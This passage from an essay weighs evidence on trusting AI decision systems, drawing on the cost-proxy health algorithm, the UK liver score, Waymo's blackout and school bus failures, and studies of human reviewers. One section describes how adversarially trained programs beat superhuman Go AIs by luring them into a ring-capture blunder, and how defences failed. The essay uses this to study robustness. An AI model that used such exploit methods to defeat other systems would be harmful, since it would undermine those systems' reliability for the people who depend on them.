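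The study's best-known estimate is that the share of Black patients among those flagged could have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure came from a simulation in which Obermeyer's team swapped healthier white patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it until the two groups at the margin were equally ill. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* instead presents it as the effect of replacing the proxy.

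Changing the target had a smaller but still large effect. When the researchers trained new models on the same data, the highest-risk group was 14.1% Black if the model predicted total cost and 26.7% Black if it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They then worked with the algorithm's manufacturer on a target that combined cost with health. In tests of this target on a national set of patients, Black patients were still sicker than white patients with the same score, but the gap was 84% smaller.

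*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that Obermeyer's team studied one algorithm at one medical centre and said the results might not apply elsewhere. The 84% is also a test result and doesn't measure what happened to patients afterwards. Still, the researchers got most of the improvement by changing what the model predicted, without a more advanced model.

### Five years of life after a liver transplant

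The American algorithm's mistake is easy to see once someone points it out, since few people think a patient with low medical bills must be healthy. The British system for allocating livers has a more defensible target.

The UK has too few donor livers for the people who need them. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, reports that until 2018 each liver went to a transplant centre according to geography, and the centre chose a patient mainly by need. Since March 2018, a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score has ranked most adults on a national list whenever a liver becomes available from a brain-dead donor. These donors provide about half of all donated livers. The score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, and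 doctors can still decline a liver they are offered.

Officials considered three aims for allocating livers, according to the charity British Liver Trust. Need would put the sickest people first and keep deaths on the waiting list as low as possible. Utility would favour the people likely to live longest after a transplant. Benefit would favour those whose lives a transplant would lengthen most. Officials chose benefit after a simulation. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that, in the simulation, benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and gave the population the most years of life.

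The score is the difference between a patient's estimated chances of being alive in five years with a transplant and without one. In an invented example, a 60-year-old has a 40% chance of surviving five years without the liver and an 80% chance with it, a benefit of 40 points. A 30-year-old has a 70% chance without it and a 95% chance with it, a benefit of 25 points. The 60-year-old gets the liver, although the 30-year-old might have used it for forty years.

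NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* says the scheme should increase the life-years gained from transplants, but a five-year measure doesn't count any years gained after the fifth. The ranking is defensible if the younger patient will probably survive the wait and can have a later liver, but not if the score keeps ranking the patient low for years while the illness gets worse.

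In its first two years, the scheme did well on the outcomes it was meant to improve. Allen and colleagues found that fewer people died while waiting and that survival after a transplant got no worse. The longer record is less impressive. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) reports that between 6% and 12% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, depending on the year they joined, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme. Survival in the first year after a transplant did not change significantly.

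Nobody could tell from those totals whether younger patients were losing out. The ages of people receiving the livers that the score covers changed by more than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.00066), while the median age of adults joining the list stayed within a year of 55. The test detects a change in the mix of ages but doesn't show which ages gained. There was also a less clear shift in age (*p* = 0.039) among people who received the other kind of liver, which transplant centres still allocate themselves.

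The patient charity PSC Support has an explanation that may connect the two changes. It represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors often diagnose in patients' twenties or thirties. The charity's September 2025 statement, *NLOS*, says that these patients commonly report longer waits, and that some centres have used the livers they control to make up for the national score.

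In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), patient groups asked officials to re-examine the weight the formula gives to age, and asked for independent experts to review the calculation. The official review largely agreed. According to PSC Support's description of a draft, the review linked these patients' disadvantage to the score's treatment of age and recommended that a revised scheme not use age as an unadjusted variable. It also recommended a score that captures more of a patient's need, possibly including quality of life, along with a tool for calculating scores and a way to appeal.

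In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that its implementation would begin. The official finding, the five-year limit and the shift in ages are fairly strong evidence that the formula disadvantaged some younger patients. They don't show how many younger patients died because of the formula, or how many older patients survived because of it.

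Neither the health algorithm nor the liver score was superhuman. The health algorithm was a commercial model of medical spending, and the British Liver Trust says that the liver score makes a "best guess" from what happened to similar patients. These two cases can't show how a superhuman system would behave, or how often good systems have bad targets. But even much better prediction would not have fixed either failure. A liver score that predicted perfectly who would be alive in five years would still leave out any survival beyond that.

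### People have narrow targets too

Defenders of delegation can fairly point out that Goodhart's law applied to people before it applied to AI, as with the rat catchers in Hanoi. MIRI, an AI safety research institute, observes that many human systems that rely on metrics fail in the same ways. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the targets people give AI systems with contracts, which also can't cover every situation.

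People tend to do some of the useful work that their targets leave out. A pharmacist whose job is to dispense tablets will probably say something if a customer's eyes have turned yellow, even if nobody measures whether she does. The staff in the prescription service spent 4 units on noticing illness although nobody counted it. If the service started paying them per renewal, they would probably notice less illness.

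*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that human agents have interests of their own, whereas an AI system has only the objective people programmed, which they can never specify completely and correctly. This difference supports both sides, because a renewal system won't cut corners to go home early, but it also won't take yellow eyes into account unless its designers thought of them.

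A more important reply is that people can inspect and correct a written target. Nobody can retrain every doctor's sense of who looks needy, but Obermeyer's team and the manufacturer changed a target and could measure the improvement. Corrections can also be quick. In September 2019 an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes accidentally changed the liver scheme too, and officials removed the change after eight days. In 2023 they set one of the liver score's factors, whether the patient was in hospital, to zero.

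Yet according to PSC Support, other adjustments that officials had already agreed on went unimplemented for more than five years. Rewriting a formula may be easier than changing people's habits, but someone still has to fund the work and prioritize it. Inspecting a formula also requires access to data. Obermeyer's team had both patients' scores and their medical records, which few outsiders ever get, and in 2025 PSC Support was still asking for patients to be able to see their own scores.

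The reply therefore works best when the owner publishes the target, outsiders can compare it with results, and somebody has a duty to fix the problems they find. A company that keeps its target secret can't claim the advantage of having written it down, because outsiders can't inspect it any more than they can inspect a doctor's intuition.

### Finding out in a particular case

People can test much of this for any given system, but they need to ask those affected what the target leaves out, then measure those things separately under the old arrangement and the new one. In the bail study, Kleinberg and colleagues checked violent crime and racial disparities, but not the jobs that defendants lost while in jail. For driverless cars, researchers would need to measure more than crashes, since a crash count leaves out a car that illegally passes a stopped school bus and hits nobody.

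Results have to be available for separate groups as well as in total. A liver allocation scheme can save lives overall while a small group on the list waits longer, and the average will barely change. Officials could estimate how many years of life patients of different ages gain under the present score, and how many they would gain if it counted survival over twenty years instead of five. The longer forecast would be less certain, which is an argument for the shorter one, but the comparison would show how much younger patients lose in exchange for that certainty.

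Increasing the pressure on the target gradually and checking the unmeasured goods at each step would also help. In the prescription service, a doctor could examine a random sample of patients each time the system moved another unit of effort to renewals. If renewals kept rising while the doctor found more missed illnesses, the service would know it had gone past the useful range. If it went straight from 4 units to 10, it would learn only that the result was bad.

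A better score probably means better decisions if the system also does better than people on the important things its target leaves out, or loses little on them and gains a lot elsewhere. If the system does much worse on something that matters, its owner should change the target before trying to improve the predictions. Some disagreements will remain even with perfect records. The NHS could know how many patients would die under allocation by need, utility or benefit, and how old they would be, and still have to decide how many extra years for a 30-year-old would justify letting a 60-year-old die.

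## Does superhuman performance hold in rare, new and hostile conditions?

A system can pursue the right target and beat people on average but fail badly in situations that barely affect the average. Some events are so rare that even a long record contains none of them. Conditions can also change, as when a city loses its traffic lights. And some people look for a system's weak spots because they can gain from its mistakes.

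### What a clean record proves

A program that reads 3,000 scans without an error may still not be perfect, since even one that errs once in 10,000 scans would probably get through 3,000 without a mistake. By the rule of three, after *N* trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*N*, which here is 1 in 1,000.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *N* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*N*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the cases the system will handle later. Both assumptions are problematic for driverless cars.

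Kalra and Paddock (2016) did the same calculation for road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. In 2013, there were about 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles Americans drove. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

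That is only the minimum. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for cars that do sometimes kill or injure people:

| What the company wants to show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no worse than the human one, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million |

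"Driving to Safety" (2016) concluded that companies could not prove through test-driving before launch that their self-driving cars were safer than human drivers. Ten years later, Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles exceed every distance the report estimated was needed to assess injury rates, and nearly match its smallest estimate for deaths.

But 275 million miles is enough only if nobody dies. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. The Waymo hardly seems to blame, but the death still counts because the figure for human drivers also includes deaths regardless of fault. One death raises the distance needed to about 435 million miles.

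Waymo added about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). At that pace, it would take more than 50 years to drive the 11 billion miles that the table gives for cars only 20% better than people. If the cars' true death rate were 80% lower than people's, about 580 million miles would give a better than four-in-five chance of showing that they were safer, and Waymo could reach that total in about a year and a half. So if its cars are as good at avoiding deaths as at avoiding injuries, Waymo may have the evidence fairly soon.

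A self-driving system's record over many miles would be evidence about ordinary driving. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Thomas (2016) wrote that the miles have to come "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as human driving. Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways, and it also provides very little evidence about how its cars perform in a citywide power outage.

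### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent a request to a remote worker to confirm that it was safe before going. So many requests came at once that the workers fell behind, and cars sat in intersections with their hazard lights flashing.

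A queue like this can form quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 cars each send a request every 80 minutes and the remote staff can answer 15 a minute. Only 10 requests arrive each minute, so nobody waits long. If a blackout makes each moving car send one every 20 minutes, requests jump to 40 a minute. About 200 cars would be waiting after ten minutes. The number would level off at about 500, because the 300 cars still moving would send only 15 requests a minute, which the staff could answer.

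At 4 p.m. during the San Francisco power outages, Waymo told the San Francisco Chronicle that it was still serving the city. Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reproduces the mayor's texts to the company's co-chief executive, including one at 5:46 p.m. about a car blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m. At 8:24 p.m. the co-chief executive told the mayor that all the locations were clear. Rides resumed on Sunday afternoon.

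In the city's account, given by the county's transportation authority (SFCTA), over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. SFCTA also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

The figure of 1,500 probably counts stops, including repeated stops by the same car. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer, and *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* (Jacobs) puts the company's whole Bay Area fleet at just over 800 cars.

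Waymo told a state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). But dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the line, on a day when emergency calls rose by 40%, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation. At a hearing in March, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote workers it had for each car.

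Phil Koopman told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, thought the cars could have avoided the jams if Waymo had let them proceed without the human check.

They could both be right, since the remote staff were the bottleneck. Waymo has mostly followed Riggs's advice, and in a wide outage it can now instruct the whole fleet to cross dark intersections without asking the remote staff. This removes the queue, but it also removes the human check when conditions are unusually strange.

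### A thousand errors on one day

The errors during the blackout were a common-mode failure, meaning that many decisions went wrong at once because they shared one cause. Suppose a thousand people each make one decision a day, and each errs independently 1% of the time. Together they average 10 errors a day and make more than 20 only about once every two years. Now suppose a single system makes all thousand decisions, getting every one right on 99 days out of 100 and every one wrong on the other day. It also averages 10 errors a day, but makes them 1,000 at a time.

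Sometimes this makes little difference. If each error is a refused loan that the bank can approve the next morning, the total harm may be about the same, and a thousand complaints in one day are easier to notice than ten. It matters much more when errors worsen one another or need the same rescuers. If each error is a stalled car and the city can tow 50 a day, the thousand people will practically never exceed that limit, while the single system will leave 950 cars in the road on its bad day. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that some of San Francisco's stalled robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so clearing them could depend on the order in which staff moved them.

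Common-mode failure also makes a clean record misleading. A 30-day test of the single system has a 74% chance of missing the bad day. The testers would then have 30,000 correct decisions, and the rule of three would seem to put the error rate below 1 in 10,000, when it is actually 1 in 100. Because the failures come by the day, the testers have only 30 trials, and can conclude only that the system fails on fewer than about 10% of days.

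Waymo's miles have the same problem. Miles are a reasonable unit for collisions, because most collisions have separate causes, but one blackout affected the whole San Francisco fleet at once, so it counts as a single test. Even if every car had handled it perfectly, that one success would have ruled out only a failure rate above 95%.

Besides the blackout, the fleet had another shared failure after the fireworks on 4 July 2026. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the same traffic near the Presidio, a large park, and some ran out of battery and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*.

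### How superhuman Go programs lose

Unlike a blackout, an opponent can deliberately look for a system's weak points. The clearest evidence of what an opponent can do to a superhuman system comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

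The attacking programs won by tricking KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. In the best-known version, the attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo fails to react until it is too late to save the ring. Human experts learned the method and could use it to beat superhuman programs consistently, without help from a computer.

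Wang and colleagues found that KataGo's weakness persisted even in versions trained against the attack. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* They trained the program on hand-built examples of the dangerous positions, put it through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and tried a different neural network design. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with other versions of the ring.

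A good average can hide such a weakness because ordinary opponents rarely find it. Suppose a program blunders in one position in a million and a game has 200 positions. An ordinary opponent would see a blunder about once in 5,000 games. An opponent who knows how to reach one of those positions could win nearly every game.

How much this matters depends on who gains from the mistakes. Patients rarely want a program to misread their scans, but someone seeking drugs may want a prescription system to approve a refill it should refuse. A bail score that uses only age and criminal record is hard to trick, since a defendant can't change either. In 2023, protesters against driverless cars in San Francisco immobilised them by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

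The danger might be smaller outside Go, because Wang and colleagues could train their attackers against KataGo itself. Few drug-seekers could practise on a prescription system thousands of times without anyone noticing. However, the attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, so keeping a system private may not be enough if an attacker can practise on a similar one. Go programs are also fairly easy to defend, since the rules never change and both players see the whole board.

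### Can people do better, and can fleets recover?

Defenders of delegation can point out that people also cope badly with new conditions. During the blackout, the city's emergency department advised residents to stay at home, and police had to direct traffic at some intersections. A fair comparison would use minutes of obstruction per mile driven, but I know of no count of even how many human drivers blocked an ambulance that day.

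There is some evidence that people managed better. One resident told Fortune that five Waymos crowded the intersection outside his home, and his Uber driver had to swerve through them to pick him up. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026) describes a June 2026 CNN analysis that found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis reportedly made dangerous moves or struggled with obstacles that people handle by instinct. Waymo said that these were largely isolated. People's mistakes tend to differ, so when one driver freezes, the next may find a way round. But people can also share an error, as when a generation of doctors learns the same wrong treatment from the same textbook.

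A defender could also argue that even a terrible day wouldn't cancel the gains from all the others. This is probably right for the blackout. By Waymo's figures, its cars drove roughly 29 million miles in the Bay Area in the first half of 2026, and in San Francisco they have 0.37 fewer serious-injury crashes per million miles than the human benchmark. That comes to about 21 serious crashes avoided a year. If a major earthquake came once in 50 years, stalled cars would have to cause about 1,000 serious injuries in it to cancel the benefit. That could conceivably happen if they trapped people in front of a fire, but it seems unlikely. This is a good reason not to ban the cars, but companies should still make simple improvements, such as suspending service earlier, that would reduce the harm without giving up the benefit.

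Software's strongest advantage is that a company can correct the whole fleet at once, whereas a driver who learns from a mistake seldom teaches anyone else. But a correction may not work the first time, as Waymo's record on freeways shows. In May 2026 the company paused freeway rides because its cars were driving into construction zones. It recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June and returned to freeways in July. In November three of its cars entered a closed construction area near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, noting that the incidents had recurred after the company's corrections.

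Waymo had similar trouble with floods. In May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that when a storm reached San Francisco that day, Waymo had tracked the weather and reduced its fleet, but cars still got stuck in the water before it paused service at around 11 a.m. Reducing the fleet was still sensible, because fewer cars could stall. A faulty fleet-wide correction would also reach every car, so releasing it to a few cars first would limit the damage.

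Using more than one system can also limit shared failures. If two systems each made 500 of the thousand decisions, and each independently failed completely one day in 100, the average would stay at 10 errors a day. Most bad days would have 500 errors, and both systems would fail together only one day in 10,000. But systems from different companies may still fail together. The blackout also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), which could have cut off any company's cars from remote help. The Go programs lost to the same attack even though they had different makers.

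A fallback that needs no outside help would be more dependable. For example, a car that lost contact with its remote workers could pull over so that an ambulance could get past. Waymo told its cars to pull over during the blackout, but only after it had decided to suspend service.

### What would justify trust in the worst cases

A city can't wait for dozens of real blackouts to see how robotaxis cope, so most of the evidence has to come from staged ones. Kalra and Paddock recommended supplementing road miles with simulations, scenario tests and pilot studies. Koopman wants regulators to demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake, and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants them to require backup remote operations, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

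One useful drill would be to cut the remote connection to 200 cars on a quiet night and count how many were still in a traffic lane ten minutes later. Simulations could then cut the connection to the whole fleet, with different streets blocked and different equipment failing. The rule of three applies here too, with each emergency counting as one trial. Ten drills without a failure would support only the claim that the fleet fails in fewer than about 26% of such emergencies, and it would take 59 to get that figure below 5%. These figures assume that the drills resemble real emergencies, but the people who design them may leave out the next kind of failure.

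Since some uncertainty will remain, a regulator should also limit how much damage one failure can do. It could cap the number of cars in a district based on how many the company can remove in an hour, and raise the cap as the drills succeed. This would fit easily into California's staged permits. Waymo would have to disclose the figures it withheld at the hearing, because the regulator can't set a sensible cap without knowing how many remote workers there are and how long cars block the road.

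Drills work less well against opponents, who can read about the last defence and try something else. The Go programs could pass a test made of old attacks and then lose to new ones. A better test of a prescription system would be to tell outsiders how the company fixed the last weakness, then pay them to spend a month trying to obtain drugs the system should refuse. If they succeeded, a low error rate among honest patients would do little to show that the system was safe.

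## Does a human reviewer improve the machine's decisions?

The usual safeguard against a system's mistakes is to have a person check its decisions before they take effect. Doctors in Utah check Doctronic's prescription renewals this way, and Waymo's remote staff checked whether it was safe to cross at traffic lights that were out. But a reviewer can also overrule the system when it is right.

Suppose a machine errs at a rate *e*, and a reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors but spoils a share *s* of its correct decisions. The final error rate is the errors the reviewer misses plus the errors the reviewer adds:

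*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*s*

The table shows what happens when a reviewer catches half of a machine's errors and spoils 3% of its correct decisions.

| Machine's error rate | Errors missed per 1,000 decisions | Errors added per 1,000 | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 24 | 12.4% |
| 5.7% | 28 | 28 | 5.7% |
| 2% | 10 | 29 | 3.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 30 | 3.0% |

The same reviewer greatly reduces the error rate of a poor machine but nearly doubles that of a good one. If a machine errs 2% of the time, a reviewer who catches every mistake but spoils 3% of the correct decisions raises the error rate to 2.9%. Review reduces errors only if *c*/*s*, the share of mistakes caught divided by the share of correct decisions spoiled, is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*, where *e* is the machine's error rate. A more accurate machine therefore needs a better reviewer, because *c*/*s* must exceed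 4 for a machine that errs 20% of the time, 49 at 2% and 999 at 0.1%.

For yes-or-no decisions, review helps only if more than half of the reviewer's overrides are right. In the 2% row, the reviewer overrides the machine about 39 times in 1,000 decisions and is right in about 10 of those 39.

The formula counts all errors equally, which is often wrong. If wrongly renewing a prescription does ten times as much harm as needlessly sending a patient to a doctor, then stopping 10 bad renewals prevents more harm than 29 needless appointments cause. Review makes most sense when the reviewer's mistakes do little harm, as when they only cause a delay.

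### Experiments with people and AI

To find out whether people improve an AI's decisions, a study has to test the AI both alone and with people. Many studies measure only whether people decide better with AI than without it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

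When people were better than the AI, combining the two outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so these are mostly studies of human review.

One group of researchers ran the same experiment with different tasks and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which is worse than the AI alone. They must have replaced at least 5% of the AI's correct answers with wrong ones, and more if they corrected any of its errors. When identifying birds in pictures, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest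 that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

People gained more from using the AI when it was the stronger party than when it wasn't, even though they wasted part of its advantage. These findings therefore don't support the inference in *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) that better models may lead to worse outcomes.

The pattern has held for newer systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but in experiments that also tested the AI alone, they did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects allowed that second comparison. AI agents also did nearly all the work of finding papers and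 extracting numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage, so the results rely on lightly checked AI work.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from a machine that outperforms them. In a 2024 trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors written cases to diagnose and let a randomly chosen half use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. But a written case is much easier for software than a patient is, because somebody has already asked the right questions and written down the answers.

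*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, which is a wider problem with the evidence. A person paid to label hotel reviews for half an hour has little in common with a judge who has heard bail cases for ten years.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied real bail decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where judges saw an algorithm's risk score and recommendation but could overrule the algorithm. Judges overruled 12% of its recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of its recommendations to detain one, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

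A judge may overrule the algorithm just because she is willing to accept more risk, which isn't a mistake. Like Kleinberg and colleagues in their bail study, Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. To estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, they used the records of similar defendants whom other judges had released.

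Under the judges, misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They were about as experienced as their colleagues and had similar politics, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overruled the algorithm about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have done better because of how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as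 race. The worse judges also became harsher after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, even though that case had almost no bearing on the next defendant.

This fits a finding about radiologists that Angelova and colleagues cite. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found that showing radiologists an algorithm's predictions didn't make them more accurate on average unless they also had contextual information about the patient. This suggests that a reviewer who has only the same information as the machine can add little.

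The bail results come from one city and rely on estimates of what jailed defendants would have done if released. However, the researchers got similar results with other methods and when they counted only violent offences. If the results hold elsewhere, a court could let only judges with good records overrule the score. The court would need years of outcomes to identify those judges, because their CVs are much like other judges' CVs.

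Judges also have reasons to agree with a score that are unrelated to accuracy. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. A lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, perhaps because a judge who follows one risks less if the defendant offends. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before standing for re-election, with little change in misconduct.

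### Automation bias and lost skills

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other information shows it is wrong. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded mammograms after seeing a grade that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggested grade was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists graded 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong.

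These figures give rough values for the review formula. For the most experienced group, *c* was about 46% and *s* about 18%, so their review would improve the machine's decisions only if the machine was wrong more than about 28% of the time. The real threshold is probably lower, because the task was to choose among several grades of suspicion, and radiologists often disagree about those grades even without AI.

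A reviewer with extreme automation bias approves everything, correcting no errors and spoiling no correct decisions. Both *c* and *s* are then zero, and the final error rate is the machine's own. The harm is that people believe there is a safeguard when there is none. Algorithm aversion is the opposite problem, in which a reviewer distrusts a good machine and spoils many of its correct decisions. Training reviewers to be more sceptical can therefore reduce automation bias but cause algorithm aversion.

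In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which was mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described why people struggle to supervise automated systems. Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People can't stay alert for long when almost nothing happens, and an operator who rarely does the job loses the skill to do it. Yet taking over from a failed machine is likely to require more skill than usual. Bainbridge also pointed out that if a computer decides better than a person because it weighs more information faster, the person can't check its decision by working it out again.

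*c* is therefore likely to fall as the machine improves. A reviewer who checks 100 decisions a day will see about two errors a day if the machine errs 2% of the time. If it errs once in 10,000 decisions, she will see about one error every 100 working days, and she may well stop looking for errors before one appears.

A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* provides some direct evidence of deskilling, the loss of a person's ability at a task that a machine now does. It looked at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors, all experienced, still did some colonoscopies without it. In the three months before the clinics introduced the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate was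 22.4% among patients they examined without AI.

The study can't show that AI caused the alarming fall of six percentage points in three months. It didn't assign patients at random, so those examined without AI in the second period may have been less likely to have adenomas. The clinics also did far more colonoscopies in that period, 1,382 compared with 795, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer adenomas. The fall could plausibly have been anywhere from about 2 to 10 points. A better test would randomly choose some doctors to use AI and others to wait, then compare how well both groups do without it.

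Even if the effect is real, it doesn't follow that hospitals should avoid the AI. Patients would be worse off only if doctors often had to work without it or failed to notice its mistakes. But a hospital that relies on doctors as a backup would need to keep them in practice.

### The school bus in Austin

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for buses correctly and then drove past them while the lights were still flashing. According to the recall documents quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, Waymo had designed the software to avoid holding up buses, so a stopped car could move off if the software classified it as being in the bus's way.

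Waymo updated the software by 17 November 2025, and on 10 December it notified regulators of a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The recall consisted of the software update, so no cars went back to a garage. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Austin's school district had counted 20 violations by 1 December, the latest of them after the update. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses, and said that the company refused.

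The safeguard failed in a different way on 12 January 2026, when a remote worker gave a Waymo the wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigator, describes a bus in Austin picking up children with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a question to the company's remote staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Four other cars had passed the bus by the time a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

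In the formula's terms, the worker turned a correct decision into a wrong one, because the car had stopped and should have stayed there. But the software had asked for help, and nobody has published what it would have done without an answer. Given the earlier defect, it might have driven on anyway. The NTSB has not yet determined a cause. Five human drivers also broke the law at the same bus, so the incident doesn't show that people are more careful than the software.

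In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's safety chief says he is confident that the cars do better around school buses than people do, and mentions more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin. He may be right, but Austin has far more human drivers than Waymos, so a fair comparison needs the number of times each group encountered a stopped school bus.

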